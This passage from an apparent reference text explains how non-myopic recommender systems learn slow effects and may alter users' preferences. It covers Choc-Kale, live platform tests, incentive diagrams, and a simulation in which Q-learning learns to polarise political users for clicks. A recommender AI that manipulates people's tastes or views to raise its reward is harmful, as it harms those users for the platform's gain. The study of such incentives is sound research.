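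The recommendations may not have caused those patterns. For example, people who watch three football clips may be more likely to watch a fourth because the clips increased their interest, or because a World Cup started that week. A model fitted to the logs predicts the fourth view equally well in either case, but a recommender trained on that model will choose clips as if its recommendations could cause the whole pattern. A fitted simulator also has little data on the unusual sequences that a non-myopic policy would try, because a myopic ranker's logs contain few of them.

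Fitting the rule to data also makes it harder to inspect. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the trade-off for simulated users that hold conversations. Older simulators follow an explicit agenda with written rules for moving between states, so a researcher can check why a simulated user acted as it did, but writing those rules requires knowledge of the subject. Neural networks learn the behaviour from data but are less transparent.

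### Language models playing users

Since about 2023, many researchers have simulated users with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A typical program gives the model a written profile of a person and a record of what that person has been shown, then asks it what the person would do next. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that most such simulators build their profiles from real interaction data.

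Here the rule for preference change is implicit in the language model. After ten football videos, the program may query the model about whether this person wants another, and the output depends on the profile, the memory and whatever the model learned in training about how people's tastes develop. The output may be reasonable, since people often write about getting hooked on things and getting tired of them. But the rule has no explicit parameter, such as y = 0.3, to look up or vary, and a new version of the model may produce a different rule.

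A simulated user's tastes can also change in ways the simulator's designers didn't intend. According to *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), existing simulators assume that one part of a profile determines what the user likes and another, the activity trait, determines only how long they browse. The paper found that during simulation the activity trait also affects what the user prefers, and that this error carries over into evaluations that use the simulated user's satisfaction. Some of an observed change in tastes may therefore come from the activity trait rather than from the recommendations.

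Several groups have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *Mirroring Users* (2025) argues that earlier simulators relied too heavily on what language models already knew, and trains its models further on feedback from real users of recommender systems. The resulting simulators match real users' preferences significantly better. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues similarly criticize simulators that give the model only a few examples to imitate. Their system, AlignUSER, learns from recorded human sessions by predicting the state that follows each action. It also generates alternative actions, which the model compares with what the person did.

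Direct comparisons of simulated users with real people are still fairly rare. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes them as scarce in interactive settings and sets out to make one for conversations in which the user is trying to complete a task. *SR-Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to look for faults in shopping recommendations, cites an evaluation of how simulated users choose items, express preferences, ask for recommendations and give feedback. In that evaluation, the simulated users deviated systematically from human behaviour.

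Agreement on tasks like these doesn't show that a simulated user's tastes change in the right way. A model could predict most of a person's clicks this week from last week's and still be wrong about how a month of different recommendations would change their tastes. To test that, researchers would have to assign real people to different feeds at random, measure their preferences before and after, and give the same feeds to simulated copies of those people. The simulator would pass if the feeds produced the same differences in preferences between the simulated groups as between the real ones, even if it got many individual clicks wrong.

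## Learning slow effects, and tests on live platforms

A learning algorithm can easily find a tenfold increase in reward, like the one in the worked example with five interactions. Changes in real users' preferences are probably much smaller and may take months to build up, so a recommender may never learn to use a nudge that would increase its reward.

### Choc and Kale

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two kinds of content. "Choc" attracts people immediately but lowers their engagement over time, as provocative or distracting posts might. "Kale" is less appealing at first, but users who get a lot of it become more satisfied with the service and engage more with everything on it.

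A single number p records the user's past exposure:

p ← βp + 1 after Kale, and p ← βp − 1 after Choc.

With β = 0.9, each recommendation counts for 90% as much as the one after it, and p stays between −10 and 10. Satisfaction s follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp)), with τ = 0.25.

Expected engagement is s × μ, where s is the user's satisfaction and μ is 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale. At any given moment, Choc's expected engagement is four times Kale's, so a myopic ranker shows only Choc. A new user with p = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so expected engagement from the first Choc is 4. By the eighth Choc in a row it is about 1.7, and it keeps falling towards 0.61.

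The next table gives long-run engagement for different mixtures. It is this reference's own calculation and uses average exposure, so p settles at ten times the share of Kale minus the share of Choc.

| Share of Choc | p | Satisfaction | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.82 | 2.62 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 75% | −5 | 0.22 | 1.45 |
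| 100% | −10 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Showing only Kale yields about three times as much engagement as showing only Choc, but a mixture with roughly one third Choc yields 50% more than Kale alone. The policy that maximises engagement therefore keeps some of the less nutritious content, showing Kale to raise satisfaction and then Choc while satisfaction is high. The order also matters slightly. Repeating two Kales and then a Choc yields about 2.86 per step, because the Choc always arrives when satisfaction is highest. Mladenov and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the long-term values, with Kale better when satisfaction is low and Choc better above a certain level.

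The user is most satisfied when shown only Kale, so even in this simple model, maximising long-run engagement isn't the same as maximising satisfaction. The user's taste stays fixed, with Choc always four times as attractive as Kale, so the model is about trust or contentment. A slow change in taste would pose the same learning problem.

### Why the benefit is hard to learn

The advantage of an action is the difference between its long-term value and that of the next-best action. In the Choc–Kale model, this advantage is small almost everywhere. Near the best mixture, replacing one Choc with a Kale lowers immediate engagement by about 4.2 units and raises later engagement by about the same amount (again this reference's own estimate, without discounting). The two effects nearly cancel, as they should close to an optimum. The later gain is also spread over many recommendations, starting at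 about 0.42 at the next one and shrinking by a tenth each time. Even that first gain is smaller than the random variation in engagement with a single item, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

A real recommender also has to estimate how satisfied the user is. To simulate this, Mladenov and colleagues added random errors to the satisfaction score, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm ten times. The estimated values of Choc and Kale became nearly indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor. More data of the same kind would not remove this error, because the data would still lack the necessary information about the user.

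The third difficulty is time. Drawing on experiments with advertising and with the diversity of YouTube recommendations, they estimate that a policy can go on affecting a user's state for 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. With γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. With γ = 0.9999 it still counts for 37% of its full value, but a higher γ also magnifies mistakes. Suppose the recommender's summary of a user's history gives slightly wrong probabilities for the next state, off by at most ε. The resulting error in long-term value can be as large as

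2ε r_max / (1 − γ)³,

where r_max is the highest possible reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies this limit by a million. That is a worst case, and typical errors should be far smaller, but it helps to explain why engineers who want a system to plan over months can't simply turn up the discount factor.

### Holding an action for several steps

Advantage amplification addresses this by making the recommender commit to a choice. In the simplest version, the recommender must repeat an action k times before choosing again. From a neutral start, one Kale raises satisfaction to 0.56 and one Choc lowers it to 0.44, a gap of 0.12 that an error of 0.3 easily hides. Five Kales raise it to 0.74 and five Chocs lower it to 0.26. The estimates of satisfaction are as noisy as before, but the gap is now 0.48, which is large enough to learn from.

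Commitment has a cost, since the recommender can't switch when the user's state changes. Mladenov and colleagues prove that the loss in long-term value is at most

2kL / (1 − γ),

where L is the most that the optimal value of an action can change from one step to the next. If L = 0.01, k = 5 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10. A policy that earns 2.86 per step is worth about 286 in total at that discount factor, so the recommender would give up no more than 3.5%.

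The guarantee is useful only if users change slowly, which they don't in the Choc–Kale model with β = 0.9. By this reference's estimate, one recommendation can change the long-term values by more than 1, so with the same k and γ the bound exceeds 1,000 and is too large to be useful. The evidence for the method in this model comes from simulation. With γ = 0.99 and noisy estimates of satisfaction, holding each action for several steps nearly doubled the return of policies that had learned from 30,000 recommendations.

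A gentler version gives the recommender an artificial penalty each time it switches actions, so that it can still react to a sudden large change, but this helped less. The paper suggests that holding actions may also produce better training data. The effects of single random recommendations mostly cancel out, whereas runs of the same kind presumably take users to very high and very low satisfaction, where the differences are easier to find.

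They also tested a recommender that could steer users more directly. Each item had a score between pure Choc and pure Kale, and the seven items on offer clustered around whatever the user had consumed last. The recommender chose a target score and presented the items so that the user was more likely to pick one near it. Holding the target for three or five steps improved the results about as much as before. The technique isn't specific to satisfaction, and would also make a slow change in interests easier to learn if the change affected later engagement.

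### A learning target from the next visit

The number of possible slates is a separate obstacle. From 500 candidates, a recommender can make more than 10²⁰ sets of ten, too many for any platform to learn a value for each. Even in Ie and colleagues' simulation with 20 topics, a method that learned a separate value for each of 1,140 slates took about six times as long to train as SlateQ.

SlateQ avoids this by calculating a slate's value as the weighted average of item values introduced earlier, so it only has to learn Q̄(s, i), the long-term value of item i once a user in state s has clicked on it. It learns this from pairs of consecutive visits. Suppose the click brings an immediate reward r, and on the next visit the user is in state s′ and receives slate A′. The learning target for the first click is

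r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q̄(s′, j),

with the sum over the items j in A′. The algorithm then moves its current estimate of Q̄(s, i) part of the way towards this target.

For example, a user watches a cooking video for 10 minutes, so r = 10. The next slate contains one video with a 50% chance of a click and a long-term value of 30, and another with a 30% chance and a value of 20. The user picks nothing the other 20% of the time, which counts as 0 here. The weighted sum is 15 + 6 = 21, so with γ = 0.9 the target is 10 + 0.9 × 21 = 28.9.

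The values on the next slate come from the same process, so over many updates, value passes back from later visits to earlier ones. A video gains value if good visits tend to follow it, whether it changed the viewer's interests or only improved their mood.

### Three weeks on YouTube

For their live test, Ie and colleagues changed YouTube's production ranker as little as possible. They kept its inputs and network structure but added an output for long-term value. This output replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in the ranking formula. The ranker multiplied each video's immediate appeal by its long-term value and put the highest scores first.

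People return to the YouTube homepage at irregular intervals, so the discount depended on elapsed time. A reward at time t₂ had γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times the weight of a reward at time t₁, where c sets the timescale. The system added up engagement over a limited number of days, but the paper does not specify how many.

The test ran for three weeks on a small fraction of users. The control group had the existing ranker, which engineers had tuned heavily for immediate engagement. Users with the long-term ranker spent more time engaged per session. The difference was consistent and statistically significant, but the paper shows its size only in a chart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists live effects of less than 1% on watch time for another reinforcement learning system at YouTube. Those tests changed single components rather than replacing the whole recommender.

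This is good evidence that planning ahead can raise engagement on a real platform, even against a strong competitor with the same information. But the test measured engagement and did not show that anyone's preferences changed. A long-term ranker could do better by recommending the first episode of a long series, or a channel with a large back catalogue, to people who would have liked it anyway. Three weeks is also a short test if users change over months. The algorithm also went through only one round of improvement, in which it learned the value of each video under the existing recommendations and then ranked by those values. Further rounds of training on data from the new policy could have moved its recommendations further from the original ones.

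### Podcasts on Spotify

Spotify's engineers planned over a longer period but asked a narrower question. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system for recommending podcasts that a listener hasn't tried. It scores each show by

P(listen) × (1 + expected return days),

where the second factor forecasts on how many of the following 59 days the person will come back to that show after a first listen. A comedy podcast with a 10% chance of a listen and 2 expected return days scores 0.3. A news podcast with a 6% chance and 9 return days scores 0.6. A myopic ranker would choose the comedy.

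In the first test, each user received one recommendation in a banner on the home screen, from a short list of shows that editors had picked for each of twelve markets. The researchers then followed the users' listening for 60 days. For about 37% of users, every policy in the test chose the same show. Among the other 63%, the long-term policy led to 81% more minutes with the recommended show, and 32% more days of listening to it, than the policy that maximised the chance of a first listen. Fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term policy, so it produced less immediate reward but more later.

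The 81% covers only the show in the banner, which is a tiny part of what anyone hears on Spotify. A second, nine-week test changed a whole row of recommendations near the top of the home screen, chosen from tens of thousands of eligible shows. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group. The gain took weeks to appear in full, and Maystre and colleagues warn that early measurements could severely underestimate it.

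They also measured how hard it would have been to learn the same thing without a specialised model. They compared the banner policies by each user's total podcast listening over 60 days, but random variation hid the difference even with 2.56 million users. To detect a difference of a given size, this method would need more than 120,000 times as much data as the specialised model. They liken the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health.

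Advantage amplification makes the effect larger, while Spotify reduced the noise by counting only listening to the recommended show. That choice also limits what the system can learn. The model assumes that a recommendation affects only the show it promotes, which the researchers admit is a simplification. If a true-crime podcast gives someone a taste for true crime, the extra hours they spend on other true-crime shows add nothing to that podcast's score. The system is non-myopic and has a clear incentive to create habits, but its score does not directly reward broader changes in a listener's tastes.

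Spotify's tests, like YouTube's, measured engagement and did not show that preferences had changed. Someone who returns to a podcast twenty times may have developed a new taste or found a show that suits their existing tastes.

### What platforms reported in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, several large platforms had made retention (whether users keep coming back) an explicit goal, but few described anything like the full sequential planning of a Markov decision process. *RecoMind* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning within single sessions, calls moving from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning costly, risky and resource-intensive. More often, platforms find a behaviour that occurs soon after a recommendation and predicts that the user will return, then train the ranker to produce more of it.

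Netflix's recommender, for example, optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as stand-ins for long-term retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue, and training gives more weight to viewing with high estimates. Reinforcement learning brought further gains in preliminary experiments, but the engineers postponed it because of the cost.

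In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker raised the company's core metric by 0.006%. The two rankers also differed in architecture, inputs and training data, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of long-term rewards alone.

A ranker of this kind still scores each item separately, but its reward includes a forecast of what the user will do later. If some recommendations bring people back because they change what people want, the forecast can include that effect, and the ranker gets a higher reward for showing them. It can't easily plan a sequence, such as showing several unpopular items now for a large gain next month.

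Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has published the most detail about how it chose its signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. The researchers trained a model to predict who would, based on what each person did on that day. Saving Pins and following long chains of related Pins were associated with becoming a regular user. Clicking a lot and browsing lightly across many topics were too, but the association reversed when the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

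Such correlations can mislead, because someone who has just started planning a wedding will save more Pins and return more often whatever Pinterest recommends. The researchers acknowledge that their link between longer sessions and faster return visits is observational. They used the analysis to choose candidates for live tests rather than as proof.

In those tests, a reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%. A penalty for Pins that people open and abandon within a second improved overall results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed falling retention among less frequent users, which a shorter test might have missed. The team shortened the cutoff to half a second for that group, and the trends for both groups became positive.

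An earlier Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), rewards recommendations that people save and later come back to. The company tested it for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited Pins rose by roughly 1%, and the effect was larger over seven days than on the same day. The published version reports a 0.1% rise in active users after deployment.

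*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. According to the paper, even a 0.02% gain in retention is highly significant at that scale. Retention effects this small can be detected only with millions of users, which is consistent with Spotify's experience that the effect of one recommendation on total listening is almost impossible to measure.

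A recommender can also learn from partial results while waiting for the full ones. The method in *Impatient Bandits* combines early signals with whatever long-term outcomes have arrived, and updates its forecast as more come in. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it outperformed both methods that relied on short-term stand-ins and methods that waited for the delayed reward.

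### Satisfaction, surveys and new interests

Researchers in this field often describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, but they usually measure total engagement over time. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, for instance, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) define long-term satisfaction as the total of signals such as clicks or ratings over a session, and test their method on simulated users. In the Choc–Kale model, a recommender that maximizes total engagement would choose the mixture with one third Choc, even though pure Kale leaves users most satisfied.

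Meta has tried surveying users instead. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey about whether users intend to return to the platform for content similar to what they have just seen. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) explains that models trained only on watch time and similar signals tend to miss people's true interests, so the company added survey answers about how well short videos match those interests. These answers are probably closer to considered preferences than clicks are. But they record what users want at the time of the survey, after months or years of recommendations. One of Meta's stated aims is also still to bring people back more often.

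Another Pinterest system comes closest to rewarding a change of interests. Wang and colleagues represent each user's established interests as clusters of similar content, and count a Pin as a new use case if it is unlike all of them. They give double weight in training to examples of users engaging with such Pins. In a live test, saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases rose by 0.18%.

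The researchers say they want to help people start using the site in new ways, because they believe retention depends on it. The ranker therefore gets extra reward when its recommendations lead people beyond their recorded interests. The test doesn't show that anyone's interests changed. A person who saves a woodworking Pin for the first time may have just discovered woodworking, or may have done it for twenty years without ever looking it up on Pinterest.

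## Which way a recommender pushes

Which way a recommender that plans ahead pushes its users depends on how they respond and on what the platform counts as reward. In Ie and colleagues' simulation with twenty topics, good documents saved the user's time, and the best learned policy raised average quality. If bad documents had saved time instead, the same algorithm could have increased its reward by showing those.

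### Why predictable tastes can pay

Suppose one person clicks on half the football videos and half the cooking videos they are shown. Another clicks on 90% of the football videos and 10% of the cooking videos. If shown equal numbers of each, both people click equally often. But a recommender with good estimates of their habits can show the second person only football, and so get 0.9 clicks per video from them, compared with 0.5 from the first person. If its recommendations could make the first person's habits like the second's, it would gain an average of 0.4 clicks per video from then on.

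One source of the worry that recommenders push people towards extremes is the idea that extreme views are easier to predict and so bring in more clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on identifying agents in causal models, mentions this suggestion. But people can be very predictable without being extreme, like someone who clicks on every gardening video. Predictable people don't always bring in clicks either, since someone who ignores every recommendation is also very predictable but earns the platform nothing.

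Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, studied this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more likely to return. Under ordinary training, the recommender gradually drew in more of the predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. The researchers then changed the training so that the system gained nothing from changes in taste. Tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, which suggests that the incentive had caused part of the drift. The rest came from the users' growing interest in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes a little.

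Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation has a similar direction, towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### From recommendation to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a learned policy that changes a user's preferences because doing so raises later reward. To work out when an algorithm could learn such a policy, they drew a causal influence diagram, using a method from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). These diagrams have square nodes for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it makes that decision.

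In their diagram of a news or social media feed, one path runs like this:

1. The system recommends a post.
2. The post changes the user's hidden preferences.
3. Those preferences affect whether the user clicks on a later post.
4. The system records the click, and the reward follows from the record.

A shorter path goes from the recommendation to a click on that post and then to the reward. Designers want the system to use this path, because its job is to get clicks by offering posts people already like. But the longer path, which goes through changes in the user's preferences, leads to the same reward.

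A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can affect its reward by way of that variable. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment in which a user sees an apolitical post but has the opinions they would have held after seeing a political one. If this change in opinions alone changes the expected number of clicks, then influencing opinions can affect the reward. The incentive exists if expected clicks change in this way for some alternative post under every policy that maximises reward.

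They also prove that an incentive of this kind is possible if and only if arrows in the drawing lead from the decision to the variable and on from there to the reward. The opinions a user holds after reading the posts meet this condition. The user's original opinions do not, because they were formed before the system made its choice, even though control over them would be useful.

The test can rule out an incentive but doesn't measure how strong one is. An effect that adds one click in a million produces the same arrows as one that increases reward tenfold. The test also leaves out side effects, so a system could substantially change someone's opinions without having an incentive to do so, because the change never affected its reward.

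### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two definitions to distinguish an arrow on a diagram from a policy that manipulates people.

A capable enough algorithm could learn to tamper with a user's preferences if the system has the incentive just described and some change in those preferences would raise its expected reward. A particular algorithm might not learn to do this, for example because slow effects are hard to learn.

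A system exploits tampering if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can train that second policy only in a simulation, where they need to change just one setting.

The second definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose a system stops showing cooking videos after the fifth in a row because a sixth would make the viewer lose interest in cooking. If recommendations didn't affect tastes, the system would have kept showing them. It therefore meets the definition of exploiting tampering, though few viewers would object.

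Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that learnable tampering is almost unavoidable in a commercial recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. To plan ahead, the system needs a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations. Recommendations affect the user's preferences, which in turn affect those responses, so there is always a path from recommendations through preferences to responses. A designer could break this path by giving up planning, or by choosing a reward that doesn't depend on observable engagement, which they consider implausible for a company whose business relies on engagement. The argument is sound, but "learnable" covers effects of any size, including ones too small for any platform to detect.

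They also claim that user tampering differs from tampering with a reward function. In reward-function tampering, the system has an internal estimate of what its designers want, and its actions can alter that estimate so that the same outcomes score higher. A recommender that receives a reward of 1 for each click has no such estimate. Each click is still worth 1 after the user has changed, but the user clicks more. The user is part of the environment, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call the problem a form of "transition tampering", meaning that the system changes how its environment responds to it.

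The distinction affects whether existing solutions can be reused. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, the known remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the protected variable has no direct effect on the next state. User preferences violate this assumption because they determine the clicks that make up the next state. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless treat both problems as cases of one. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and they allow it to affect everything else. Their approach removes the obstacle in principle, but it requires the designer to estimate how preferences would have developed without the system's influence.

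### Thirty political posts

To test whether an algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and every click earns 1. Each of the five user types starts with its own probability of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
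| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These numbers change only when a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, or the reverse. The program then multiplies the user's probability of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. The researchers capped every probability at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic.

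The recommender can't observe the probabilities or the user's type. It has six counts, which record how many posts it has shown from each source and how many clicks each source has received. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state from the rewards that follow. The researchers used a basic version without a neural network because, unlike deep Q-learning, it provably converges to the best policy.

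The trained policy ran 10,000 times with each type of user. With a left-wing user, it shows centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the user's responses reveal their type. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicks on. For the remaining half it shows mostly left-wing posts, which the user now likes more than before. The pattern is reversed for right-wing users.

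Centrist users, whom the rule can't polarise, get a mix of posts in proportion to their initial tastes. This isn't quite optimal, because a centrist is twice as likely to click on a centrist post as on any other.

The policy was similar each time the researchers retrained it. It also generalized to users who were not in its training, such as one who clicks on 50% of left-wing posts and 5% of all others.

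### How much the manipulation earned

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two others. One picks a source at random every time. The other, modelled on a multi-armed bandit, picks at random for the first ten posts, then uses whichever source has earned the most clicks per post so far. They plot the rewards and report that the bandit-style policy earned a total reward similar to the learned policy's.

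The next table shows why for the strong-left user. It is this reference's own calculation, and it assumes that every right-wing post raises the left-wing click probability by exactly 5.5%.

| What the system shows | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| A random source every time | 7.3 |
| Random sources for 10 posts, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 |
| 4 left-wing and 4 centrist, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 |
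| 4 left-wing and 4 centrist, then 7 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.4 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 |

A system that could identify the user at the start would gain a lot from manipulation, getting 14.8 clicks instead of 12. The learned policy has to identify the user first. In the fifth row, which roughly follows that policy's three phases, this takes eight posts, and the seven right-wing posts that follow add only about 0.6 clicks to the total. The bandit-style policy does about as well, partly because it accidentally polarises the user. Its ten random posts include three or four right-wing ones on average, which raise the user's left-wing click probability from 0.40 to about 0.48.

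Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training produced the manipulative policy when a cruder one received about as much reward. The worry is fair, because an optimiser will favour a policy for even a small gain, and the reward includes no penalty for hardening someone's political views. But since the two totals were so close, a designer could probably rule out this kind of policy here without losing much reward.

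### What rests on the assumed rule

The rule that opposing posts polarise people produces the three phases. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses about 0.3 clicks at first, but adds about 0.022 clicks to every left-wing post that follows, so it increases total clicks only if at least 14 left-wing posts follow. The simulation assumes that an opposing post raises the probability of a click on later left-wing posts by 5.5% on average. By the same arithmetic, if the increase were less than about 2.6%, showing this user right-wing posts would never increase total clicks.

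What a recommender shows depends as much on how posts change users' preferences as on how large the change is. If left-wing posts, rather than right-wing ones, hardened left-wing users, the best policy would be to show left-wing posts from the start, with no detour through right-wing ones. If right-wing posts made these users less keen on left-wing ones, there would be no reason to show them right-wing posts. The simulated users also never get annoyed and leave, though several unwelcome posts in a row might well drive real people away.

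Kasirzadeh and Evans took the rule from research in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing side often became more polarised. They say that it is a large simplification and that they weren't trying to model polarisation accurately. As in other simulations with a built-in effect, the finding is about the algorithm. When there was a profitable way to change users, ordinary Q-learning learned it from clicks alone, including which users it applied to and the right direction to push each one.

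### When the platform names the target

In proactive recommendation, the platform chooses the direction. It names an item that the user hasn't tried, and the system looks for a series of recommendations that will make the user more likely to accept it. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of leading a science-fiction fan to a comedy. The system might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*, so that each film is a small step from the one before.

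Kasirzadeh and Evans worried about a system that learns to change users because doing so increases its reward. Here the platform directly rewards the system for changing users, using a reward with three parts.

The increment of interest (IoI) compares the predicted probability that the user would accept the target before and after the path:

IoI = log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history).

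With natural logarithms, an IoI of 0.7 means the probability has about doubled. IoI measures only relative change, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% gives the same score as a rise from 20% to 40%.

The increment of rank (IoR) is the number of places the target climbs in the user's predicted ranking. If the target was 900th before the path and 200th after it, the IoR is 700.

The click-through rate (CTR) is the predicted probability that the user accepts an item, given everything before it, averaged over all items on the path. It keeps the system from proposing a path that nobody would follow.

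The total reward is a weighted sum of three separate rewards. A policy first learns from old viewing or buying histories in which neighbouring items share a feature, such as genre. It then generates new paths, and reinforcement learning strengthens the choices that lead to high rewards.

### The bias towards long paths

When Hou and colleagues applied a standard training method, it failed within a few hundred updates. The policy was producing nearly identical paths for everyone, all ten items long, the maximum length.

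The cause was that each item adds to the total reward. If a typical extra item adds 0.3, an ordinary path of ten items earns 3.0, while an excellent path of three items, each adding 0.5, earns only 1.5. Early in training, the sampled paths differ far more in length than in quality, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to stop less often. Hou and colleagues proved that, for a simplified policy that decides only whether to continue, training drives the probability of stopping towards zero if every extra step has a positive average reward.

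Their correction subtracts the average reward per step from each step. In the example, an ordinary path now earns zero whatever its length, and the excellent short one earns 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6. They estimate the averages during the first pass through the training data and then keep them fixed. They also divide each of the three parts of the reward by its standard deviation, because the parts have very different scales.

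A second change reduces noise. The standard method credits every item with the reward of the entire path, including rewards that came before it. ProRL credits an item only with the rewards that follow, and compares that credit with the average for other paths at the same position. On the film dataset, path length then settled at just under four items.

There, the first correction lowered the policy's CTR from 0.97 to 0.85 but raised its IoI from 1.24 to 2.85. Without the correction, the policy had learned to recommend things people would accept anyway, which is more or less what an ordinary recommender does.

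### Results on three datasets

Hou and colleagues tested ProRL on records of films (MovieLens-1M), video games (Steam) and books (Amazon-Book). The fourth column below converts the IoI into the typical factor by which the target's probability was multiplied, assuming natural logarithms.

| Dataset | CTR | IoI | Probability of accepting the target | IoR | Best IoI of any earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
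| MovieLens-1M | 0.85 | 2.85 | × 17 | 728 | 2.49 |
| Steam | 0.56 | 1.12 | × 3 | 340 | 0.33 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.86 | 2.98 | × 20 | 1,383 | 1.73 |

ProRL beat nine other methods on every measure and every dataset. Several of the others shifted the target's probability a lot, but by recommending items that users would often refuse. One of these, which picks each item by a fixed formula, reached an IoI of 2.25 on the film dataset but a CTR of only 0.45.

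Steering still lowered the click-through rate on two of the datasets. On Steam, the policy's rate fell from 0.75 before reinforcement learning to 0.56 afterwards. The rate fell by about 0.01 on the film dataset and rose on the book dataset.

The untuned policy could already produce most of the effective paths, though rarely, and reinforcement learning mainly made them common. When Hou and colleagues drew ten paths from the untuned policy for each user and kept the best, the average IoI was 3.36 on the films and 3.08 on the books, higher than ProRL's.

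### A predictor in place of a person

These tests involved no people, so they changed no one's taste. The probabilities come from SASRec, a model trained on past records to predict what someone will choose next. To score a path, the program adds the whole path to the user's history and runs SASRec again. It does so even on Steam, where users are predicted to turn down a large share of the items.

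The choice of predictor makes a big difference to the scores. Hou and colleagues scored the same paths with a second model, GRU4Rec, which was not used in training. ProRL still had the highest IoI on all three datasets, which they take as evidence that it learned general principles of guidance. But its IoI fell from 2.85 to 2.46 on the films, from 2.98 to 1.77 on the books, and from 1.12 to 0.20 on Steam. On Steam, the target's probability rises by about 22% under the second model, compared with a tripling under the first.

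Even if the two agreed, that wouldn't settle the question. Both have the weakness of simulators fitted to logs, because people who chose *WALL-E* and *Zootopia* for themselves may already have liked comedies.

Predicted interest can also rise because the recommender has learned more about a user whose preferences haven't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how this could happen on a live platform. If a recommender rarely shows someone a category, it collects little evidence about whether they like it, so it keeps showing it rarely. When a temporary campaign promotes the category, the user's responses reveal an interest they already had, and their feed stays different after the campaign ends.

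An IoI of 2.85 could reflect the same process. The path may have given the viewer a taste for comedy, or SASRec may have inferred from the path a taste the viewer already had. Only measuring real people's tastes could distinguish these explanations.

### Steering users for the sake of items

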